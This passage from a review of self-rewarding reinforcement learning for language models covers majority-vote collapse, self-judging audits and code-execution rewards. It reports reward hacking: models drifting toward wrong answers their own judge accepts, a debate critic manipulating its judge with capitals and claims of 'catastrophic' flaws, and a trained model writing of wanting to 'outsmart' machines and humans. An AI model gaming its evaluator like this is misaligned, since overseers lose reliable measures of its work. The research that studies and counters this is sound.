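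Wrong labels alone do not cause a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on majority-vote answers collected once from the base model and stored. These labels kept all the base model's mistakes, yet training was much more stable than SRT and reached about the same accuracy. Because the stored labels are fixed, a model that starts answering "1" to everything disagrees with most of them and loses reward, whereas labels from a fresh vote would change along with the model.

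Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, traced the shortcut to the tokens that make up the final answer. During majority-vote training, the probabilities of these few tokens moved much further from the base model's than those of the reasoning tokens before them. They therefore kept a vote-based reward but blocked updates to the answer tokens, so that the reward could change only the reasoning. They also gave partial credit to less popular answers and added votes by having the model compare pairs of solutions.

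On Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 43.25% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.90% for training on true answers and 41.42% for ordinary majority voting at its best point. It stayed close to the true-answer run through ten passes over 7,500 MATH problems, while ordinary majority voting fell to near-zero accuracy. The method also collapsed when only the block was removed.

These results weaken He and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is a fundamental limit of self-derived rewards. Confident errors remain a problem, since a wrong majority answer still earns the most reward. The models were also trained on problems from MATH, where Shafayat and colleagues' runs lasted longer than on DAPO, so the method has not yet been tested on the harder case.

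Shafayat and colleagues found two simpler precautions. One was to hold out 1% of DAPO with true answers and stop training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small outside check was enough to keep most of the gain. The other was to train only on the third of DAPO where the base model's answers agreed most, which requires no true answers. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it became about as accurate as a model trained on true answers for all of DAPO. The reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut.

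### Small training sets and test-time training

The amount of training data also affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The runs with 128 problems or fewer did not collapse, while those with 512 or more did. At the end, the KL divergence from the base model was about twice as large for the model trained on 512 problems as for the one trained on 32.

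Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason why the size of the problem set matters. Once all the model's solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that problem. This soon happens throughout a small set, but a large set keeps supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree, so training continues to reward any habit that produces agreement regardless of the problem.

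This makes majority voting better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it is about to be tested on. In TTRL, a test-time training method by Zuo and colleagues, the model writes 64 solutions to each problem for the vote and trains on 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, it improved almost as much as a model trained on the true answers to the same problems.

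The model improved on AIME even though only 37% of the majority answers were right at first. When the majority answer was wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly earned no reward. These "lucky hits" were common because the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers, and 92% of the individual rewards were right. Prior knowledge still mattered. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

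A model trained with TTRL can also beat the base model's majority vote. He and colleagues report that a vote over 1,024 solutions by the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems, while single attempts by the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. They attribute both figures to AIME 2024, but the second is identical to Zuo and colleagues' result on AMC, and both probably come from there. On either benchmark, the trained model must have solved some problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong, so the theorem's central assumption failed here, to the model's benefit.

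Training on one problem evidently changed the model's answers to others. He and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves a broader range of problems than the base model, but a majority vote can't establish that, because a correct answer that appears in a tenth of the solutions loses the vote even though the model can produce it.

Training on majority votes can improve accuracy on other problems even when the majority labels are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 DAPO problems for which the base model's most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the majority labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. The model may have learned something that does not depend on the answer, such as keeping to the required format or finishing within the length limit. In Zuo et al.'s experiment on the easiest MATH-500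 problems, for example, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Even random rewards have raised the scores of some Qwen models, so gains like these are weak evidence that the votes were informative.

A small training set does not guarantee a good result either. Ye and colleagues applied ordinary majority-vote training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2024. Before training, the model solved seven of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Afterwards it solved only two, but solved those two on every attempt, and its average accuracy hardly changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%. On AIME 2025, it went from solving two problems at least once to solving none. The training sharpened the model's output with almost no benefit because its most frequent answers were mostly wrong.

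### Collapse as a measure of the base model

The time a model takes to collapse varies widely. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had also been trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable throughout.

He and colleagues measured this variation with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained on true answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring it also took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models on true answers, so it could help developers choose a base model.

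Seven models are a small sample. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no true answers, which conflicts with their definition, since counting how many rewards agree requires the true rewards. A version without true answers would have to detect the collapse in some other way, perhaps by waiting until all the solutions to every problem agree.

### The Countdown experiment

The model's own verdicts worked much better in one of He and colleagues' experiments, which used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 17 and a target of 62, one solution is 17 × 4 − 6. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one takes a few steps of arithmetic.

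The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression. Given a separate prompt, it then checked whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. Its verdict, true or false, was the reward. For comparison, other runs based the reward on trajectory-level entropy or on a program that calculated the result. The program also measured accuracy on 1,000 further puzzles.

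Both models became more accurate with their own verdicts as the reward than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts matched the program's less often, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checking. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, and the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions did better still, starting above 60% accuracy and passing 80%. It succeeded with both checking prompts the team tried, while the base version succeeded with only one.

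The rising share of correct expressions is the important result. Agreement above 50% is weak evidence by itself that the judge can tell correct expressions from incorrect ones. If 70% of the expressions are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the program 70% of the time but has zero discrimination.

He and colleagues class this method as external, alongside program runs and proof checkers, because it uses a task in which checking is much easier than solving. This classification has some merit, since a Countdown puzzle includes everything needed to check a solution, while an ordinary mathematics problem does not include its answer. The rules of arithmetic also determine whether an expression is correct, regardless of the model's judgment.

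The model determined the reward by checking the arithmetic itself, without a program. Its verdicts came from the same weights that training was changing, and they varied with the stage of training and the wording of the prompt. By the definition used here, this is a self-judged loop, on a task that makes self-judgment unusually easy. He and colleagues argue that an external verifier stays equally reliable as the model improves. That is true of the program in their comparison run, but it isn't guaranteed for a model that checks its own arithmetic.

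## A hidden-answer audit of a model that grades itself

Self-judged training brought real progress in the Countdown experiment, but Zhou reported the opposite outcome in July 2026. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics while a program compared its answers with a hidden key. The verdicts became much more favourable, but the answers were not correct any more often. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) later followed up on this experiment.

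### Two rounds of self-judged training

The main runs used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then graded every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. The program paired an answer that passed with one that failed on the same question, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the passing answer.

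The audit used 1,319 separate test questions. A program checked whether each final number exactly matched the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt, and the results never affected training.

Averaged over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%. The share that were correct stayed near 20%.

That accuracy is very low for this model, which solves 93% of these problems when it works them out as a judge. Zhou kept it low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking only for a final answer and a trace of the working in a fixed format. This puts an easy test near the limit of what the model can do, where Zhou considers self-judging most dangerous, and gives the judge many wrong answers to accept. With chain-of-thought reasoning switched on, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09, compared with 0.74 in the main runs.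 The 0.74 gap therefore comes from a model that is wrong most of the time, and is a poor estimate of how much self-judging distorts scores on problems a model can already solve.

### Where the gap comes from

If *A* is accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects), then

pass rate = A × (1 − FNR) + (1 − A) × FPR

Subtracting *A* from both sides gives

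gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

The gap cannot exceed 1 − A, so a model that is right 93% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.07. At 20% accuracy the limit is 0.80, and the main runs came close to it.

Zhou also reports the rates for three model sizes on a slightly easier subset of 128 test questions, which lets us check the formula.

| Model | Accuracy after training | FPR before | FPR after | (1 − A) × FPR after | Reported gap |
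|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

False positives account for practically the whole gap. The small remainders imply that the judges rejected no more than about 5% of correct answers.

The false-positive rates come from a frozen copy of the original judge, so the judge had not become more lenient. The number of wrong answers hardly changed either, but they became more convincing. Whenever the judge passes one wrong answer and fails another, DPO trains the model to write more like the first. Over many such pairs, the model moves towards the kinds of error that the judge accepts. Zhou calls these regions of plausible wrong answers "false-positive basins". The new false positives were shorter on average than the old ones and cleanly laid out, with mistakes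 in the arithmetic, so padding does not explain why the judge accepted them.

### Judges from other model families

Judges that had taken no part in training also accepted many of the wrong answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the 4B model's wrong answers. Over the training, the share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The original judge still accepted 71.9% when its prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. When Zhou used the Llama judge for the training reward, the gap was still 0.40.

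These results seem to conflict with a much broader comparison. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models verify solutions on nine benchmarks. The solutions came from the model itself, from other models in its family, or from other families. They measured "verifier gain", which extends the generation-verification gap to pairs of different models. Gains were smallest when models verified their own solutions and largest when they verified those of another family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

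Training models to reason widened the difference. In both Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined, it raised the false-positive rate for a model's own answers and lowered the gain from self-verification, but made the models better at checking other families' answers. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

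*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every verifier tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. This held after adjusting for each verifier's overall leniency, so a general tendency to accept too much doesn't explain the bias towards a model's own errors.

The two sets of results are consistent because the solvers in Lu and colleagues' study had never trained against the verifiers, whereas Zhou's model had spent two rounds learning which mistakes pass. The solvers made ordinary mistakes, which a model with different habits is more likely to catch. Choosing a judge from another family gives training a better starting point, but that advantage can shrink as the model finds errors that judges from both families accept. The 4B judge's verdicts became almost uninformative. Its discrimination fell to 0.06,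 which at 20% accuracy and a 94% pass rate gives a verifier gain of about one percentage point.

### Why combining judges leaves the shared errors

A natural remedy is to require several judges to agree. Zhou accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all passed it. In the most favourable run, the three together still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for the strictest judge alone.

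The theoretical argument starts from a single number, *s*, for how plausible an answer looks. Judge *i* accepts the answer with probability q_i(s), which rises with *s*, and the judges decide independently once *s* is fixed. Now take any rule for combining their verdicts in which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail, and in which unanimous acceptance is always a pass. Majority voting, averaging with a fixed threshold and unanimity all qualify. The probability h(s) that the combined judge accepts then also rises with *s*, and

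h(s) ≥ q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × q_n(s)

If three judges each independently accept an answer with probability 0.95, even the unanimity rule accepts it with probability 0.86, and at 0.99 each, that rises to 0.97. Adding judges lowers this probability, but it still approaches 1 as each judge's probability of accepting approaches 1. The argument does not apply if one judge relies on something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program.

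The judges' errors were more closely linked than in this model. All three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% that independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted. Training on the unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

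Shared errors are also common among stronger judges, without any training against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

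n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that classified how pairs of sentences relate, and obtained about 2.2. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

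Asking one judge many times has a similar limit. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, considered pairs of one correct and one wrong answer by the same model. If *p* is the probability that the wrong answer scores at least as high, it splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias, and the second is variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one scoring to the next. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer a slightly higher score on average, and *p* is 0.6 for a single scoring. Averaging many scores removes the variance, but *p* rises towards 1 because the average reliably favours the wrong answer. In experiments with two models on mathematics, code and puzzles, variance kept falling as the judge scored more often, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues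 estimate that bias would eventually account for 91–99% of the ranking error.

### Answering before judging

One change to the procedure did work. Zhou had the judge write down its own answer first, and accepted the candidate only if the two answers matched. If the candidate answers 17 × 24 with 388, the judge first computes 408, and the candidate is rejected however neat its working looks. Gozel calls this commit-first judging.

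With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the rule cut the false-positive rate on the trained model's wrong answers from 71.9% under the recompute prompt to 1.2%. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. The judge could see the candidate throughout, so hiding it was not essential. A stricter version that hid the candidate accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set, for a discrimination of 0.96. Discrimination for a Llama-3.1-8B judge rose from 0.08 to 0.91 when it committed to its own answer first.

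A simple bound explains why. Suppose the judge's own answer does not depend on the candidate. It can then match a wrong candidate only when it is itself wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Accuracy here means accuracy on the audit questions with wrong candidates. For a judge that is right 93% of the time, the bound is 0.07. The observed rate is lower because two wrong answers often differ. The recompute prompt's rate of 0.719 is about ten times the bound, so the judge was not comparing the candidate with an independent answer, although it was prompted to work one out. Zhou describes such a judge as anchored on the candidate.

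Anchoring also occurs with images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations made 14 judges more willing, on average, to accept both right and wrong answers about pictures. This could happen even on questions a judge answered correctly on its own.

Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. Zhou reports token limits for a later run with Gemma, in which the ordinary judge had 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem had 2,048 and its reasoning mode switched on. Qwen3-4B also had to answer without reasoning when it was the model in training, which helps explain why it was right 20% of the time in that role and 93% as the judge. The commit-first rule makes the judge use an ability that the answering format had suppressed. The advantage should be smaller where judge and solver have the same resources.

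A panel can also follow this principle if its members solve the problem and never grade anyone else's work. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, choosing by the model's own scores gave a correct answer 30.0% of the time, and the majority vote among its solutions was correct 36.7% of the time. Using the most common answer from a panel of four models from different families raised accuracy to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. Such a panel still fails when all its members share a misconception. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the four models gave the same wrong answer to four of 198 questions, after Liu set aside two grading errors.

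### The limits of a judge's own ability

The independence bound offers little protection when the judge usually gets the problem wrong. Zhou demonstrated this on code, without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and a judge selected the one it rated best. Hidden tests then showed whether the selected program worked.

When the 1.7B model judged its own work, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.59 with 16. The share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The additional programs mostly gave the model more chances to select a wrong program that it judged correct.

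Committing to a solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.38 to 0.23. It increased the gap for the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 0.59 to 0.64. Results were similar when the judges had to commit to a complete program instead of a sketch of the algorithm.

Gozel shows that the threshold depends on the task as well as on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python functions in each of 12 rounds, and a program kept those that scored best on visible tests and with a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. In two runs of one of the tasks, merging overlapping or touching intervals, 90 and 93 of the 96 functions received high scores but failed hidden tests. A typical function merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With the commit-first rule, the count was zero in both runs.

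On a second task, reading durations from text, the same rule raised the count from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so functions that agreed with it scored well. In one run, the final functions passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution. The study covers only four small tasks, and only these two left room for such errors. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, recommends having a judge solve some tasks with known answers before anyone relies on it. In such a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one.

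Not every self-judged run goes wrong. Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the judge's false-positive rate did not rise. In three further runs, Zhou replaced the self-judge with a different model, Qwen3-4B, which solved the problems independently to provide the reward. Its false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%.

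### Accurate verdicts and flat accuracy

Zhou retrained Qwen3-4B with the reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Across three runs, this reward stopped the inflation, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed essentially flat.

A control run with the same data and algorithm rewarded exact matches with the true answer. Accuracy rose by about 0.03, and the judge's pass rate no longer diverged from it. This shows that training against the judge caused the inflation, since the same amount of DPO on true answers did not produce it. Only the outside signal produced a measurable gain in competence, and that gain was small.

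The training was probably too short, and had too few usable pairs, to show how much training on true answers can improve accuracy. An exact-match pair needs one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. If each sampled answer had a 20% chance of being correct, all four answers to a question would be wrong 41% of the time, and those questions would provide no pairs. Each round also had only 128 questions and at most 96 updates. In Shafayat and colleagues' much longer runs, training on true answers about doubled accuracy.

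Liu found larger differences when fine-tuning models on selected solutions to 6,000 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 1.5 percentage points on MATH-500 when its own majority vote selected the solutions, 4.5 when the consensus of three other models selected them, and 5.5 when the true answers were used. The larger Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.0, 8.5 and 10.5 points in the same three conditions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the outside signal appears to matter most when the model's own answers are unreliable.

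*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also uses mathematics problems with hidden answers. When a language-model judge alone provided the reward, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the peak from training on true answers. The critic also learned to manipulate the judge, using capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of the critic's visible criticism, accuracy collapsed.

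## Code execution: Absolute Zero and judges that run programs

The simplest outside check for code is to run it. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns a result that persuasive wording can't change.

Training on true answers normally requires a set of problems and their answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs neither, because a single model writes the problems and then solves them, while a code interpreter computes the right answers.

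### One program, three tasks

Every task in Absolute Zero starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the model proposes this program, with 408 as the input:

`def f(n): return sum(int(d) for d in str(n))`

The program adds the digits of a whole number, so the interpreter returns 12. Hiding the program, the input or the output produces three kinds of task.

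| Task | What the model sees | What it must write | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output ("deduction") | The program and 408 | 12 | Compares it with the stored output |
| Find an input ("abduction") | The program and 12 | A number whose digits add up to 12 | Runs the program on it |
| Infer the program ("induction") | 408 → 12, 17 → 8 and a short description | A program that adds digits | Runs it on hidden pairs, such as 24 → 6 and 388 → 19 |

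In the second task, 93 and 408 are equally good answers. In the third, the hidden pairs catch a program that only stores the two visible outputs, but like any set of tests, they can miss subtler mistakes.

### The loop and its rewards

Training began with one program that returns its input unchanged. Before any updates to its weights, the base model wrote a store of further tasks. In each later round, it was given several tasks from the store and had to write a different one. For the third kind of task, it wrote new inputs and a description for a program already in the store.

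The interpreter then rejected proposed programs that raised an error or returned nothing, and a filter excluded those using packages that could harm the machine. The interpreter also ran each program twice and rejected it if the outputs differed. Two runs are a weak test of consistency, since a program that gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would pass 82% of the time.

The model attempted the remaining tasks, Python marked its answers, and training updated the same weights for both roles. The basic rewards are

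solver reward = 1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

proposer reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

where *s* is the share of the model's attempts at the task that succeed. A penalty then replaces the solver's 0 with −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and any badly formatted response gets −1.

If the model attempts a task eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.5 when four do, and zero when all or none do. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

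The interpreter supplies correct labels and removes invalid tasks. The model chooses what to practise, and its own success rate determines which level of difficulty is rewarded. The interpreter doesn't check whether a task is worth solving, so a pointless program passes as easily as an instructive one. It also doesn't check the description in the third kind of task, so a misleading description could leave the solver guessing which of many programs to write.

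### Results against human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a general one and Coder, which is specialised in code. They tested both on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which used the three task types. The table compares each with the best-scoring model trained from the same version on human-curated problems.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
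|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untrained) | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None (untrained) | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's headline result is a score of 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model, but the two models had different starting points. Training on the curated mathematics problems worked better than Absolute Zero when both started from the general version, while Absolute Zero scored six points higher when both started from the Coder version.

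The improvement in mathematics is striking because the model practised only on code. In the two Coder runs in the table, curated coding problems added 4.6 points in mathematics and Absolute Zero added 15.2. This comparison is fairer than the one Zhao and colleagues make with models trained on curated coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by 0.65 points on average. Several of those models began from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve.

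Some of the gain may still come from learning to present answers properly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7 overall without Absolute Zero training, almost the same as the untuned version scored after it. All these scores come from one attempt per problem, so they don't show whether the model learned to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero training. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest of the three Coder models levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written mathematics problems.

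The interpreter checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. In one chain of reasoning from the Llama run, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

### What the ablations isolate

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model. The full system scored 46.8 overall. Training only on predicting outputs lowered the score to 43.3, and leaving out only the program-inference tasks lowered it to 43.8.

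Rewarding the proposer mattered less. When the model still wrote the tasks but trained only on solving them, the overall score fell by 1.4 points to 45.4. Replacing the earlier tasks shown to the proposer with a fixed prompt lowered the overall score by more than twice as much, to 43.8, and the mathematics average by five points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeing earlier tasks leads the proposer to write more varied ones.

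None of these tests replaces the interpreter's labels with the model's own, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on the outside signal. R-Zero, which divides writing and solving problems in a similar way, shows what can happen without an interpreter.

### R-Zero: the same game with voted labels

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the label, as in TTRL. Apart from a penalty for repetition, the Challenger's reward is

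1 − 2|p − ½|

where *p* is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most frequent one. The reward is highest when exactly half of them agree. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

This design puts difficulty and label quality in conflict. The Challenger gets more reward for a problem that splits the Solver's answers than for one on which they nearly all agree, but the answer that wins a split vote is less likely to be right. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because a program's output is no less certain when it is harder to predict.

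Huang and colleagues measured the consequences on Qwen3-4B-Base. They checked the labels twice, first treating GPT-4o's answers as correct and then Gemini's. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks; the base model's average was 42.6.

| Round | Labels correct, per GPT-4o | Labels correct, per Gemini | Score | Labels correct with one shared model, per Gemini | Score with one shared model |
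|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The two checks gave different figures for how many labels were right, and both graders can make mistakes, but the figure fell steadily in both checks. The score peaked in the third round. Smaller models peaked sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round.

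Using the same model to write and solve problems made the labels worse from the start. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but overconfidence cannot change its labels.

Benchmark scores alone do not show which source of labels is better. In its own comparison, R-Zero, which had written its problems in mathematics, scored slightly higher than Absolute Zero in that subject.

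### Wrong labels or repetitive problems

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of R-Zero's decline. The 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the 4B model was still improving at 49%, so the decline does not start at the same label accuracy in every model. This is limited evidence, because a larger model may be able to improve despite more wrong labels.

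In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) blame repetition. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each new R-Zero problem was equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier problems. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell.

The penalty missed the repeats for two reasons. It compared problems only within the current batch, so the Challenger could return to old ones in later rounds. It also measured shared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can look different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same equations.

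R-Diverse keeps a record of past problems and penalises the Challenger for generating similar ones. To compare solution methods, a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each problem into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model measures how similar the programs are. The code only describes the solution method, and the answer labels still come from a majority vote.

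With this change, the 4B model improved throughout five rounds and reached 52.6. By then, R-Zero had fallen to 42.9, almost back to the base model's score. The 8B model reached 56.5 with R-Diverse, while R-Zero's score fell from 54.7 to 53.1, still well above the base model's 49.2. Removing the record of past problems lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

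Li and colleagues thus show that training on majority-vote labels does not always cause a decline within five rounds. Wrong labels may still contribute to a decline, since changing the set of problems may also have made the votes more accurate. Five rounds are only 75 training steps for the Solver, and some of the majority-vote runs by Shafayat and colleagues took hundreds of steps to deteriorate. A cleaner test would keep R-Zero's problems and correct only their labels.

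*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports another sign of narrowing in R-Zero. A measure of varied wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the problems had become much longer, which also made them harder without requiring deeper reasoning.

Their own system, R-Few, shows the Challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains the Solver on such examples. With 5% of a collection of 232,000 examples, it raised the 8B model's average over nine benchmarks to 56.7, versus 53.7 for R-Zero, and kept the length and variety of the problems stable. This result fits both explanations, because the human examples bring in new subjects as well as reliable answers.

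Correct labels also do not guarantee varied tasks. Absolute Zero scored three points lower when its proposer could no longer see earlier tasks, even though Python still provided the answers. Yu and colleagues list Absolute Zero among the methods that often level off early, but the training curves they show as evidence are from R-Zero.

### Giving the interpreter to the judge

Absolute Zero works because every task is a program. Most requests are not programs, but many include something a program could check. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a letter, all in capitals, in which O appears at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, judging two attempts by reading them, counted 23 and 20 Os, decided that both had failed, and preferred the second. A judge that could run Python counted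 58 and 60, found that the second attempt was not entirely in capitals, and chose the first.

Xu and colleagues call this judge TIR-Judge, for "tool-integrated reasoning". It can write code, read the result and continue reasoning, running code up to three times per judgment. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 sets of answers whose ranking was already known. Some rankings came from people. Others came from having several models solve problems with known solutions, or follow instructions that a program could check, and automatically marking their answers right or wrong.

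The reward for a judgment is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

*C* is 1 if the judge ranks the answers correctly and 0 otherwise. *V* is 1 if the code runs without errors, stays within the limit and follows the required format. A correct verdict reached through faulty code therefore earns only 0.1. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, *V* is 1 only if the judge runs no code, which discourages pointless checks.

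Access to Python helped little without this training. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark in which a judge must identify the better answer, Qwen3-8B scored 65.5% without the tool and 65.7% with it. After training, it scored 75.7%. The best text-only judge of similar size in the comparison scored 66.9%.

That judge had different training data, so Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with Python was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, where there was something to compute, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

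### Improvement without a teacher

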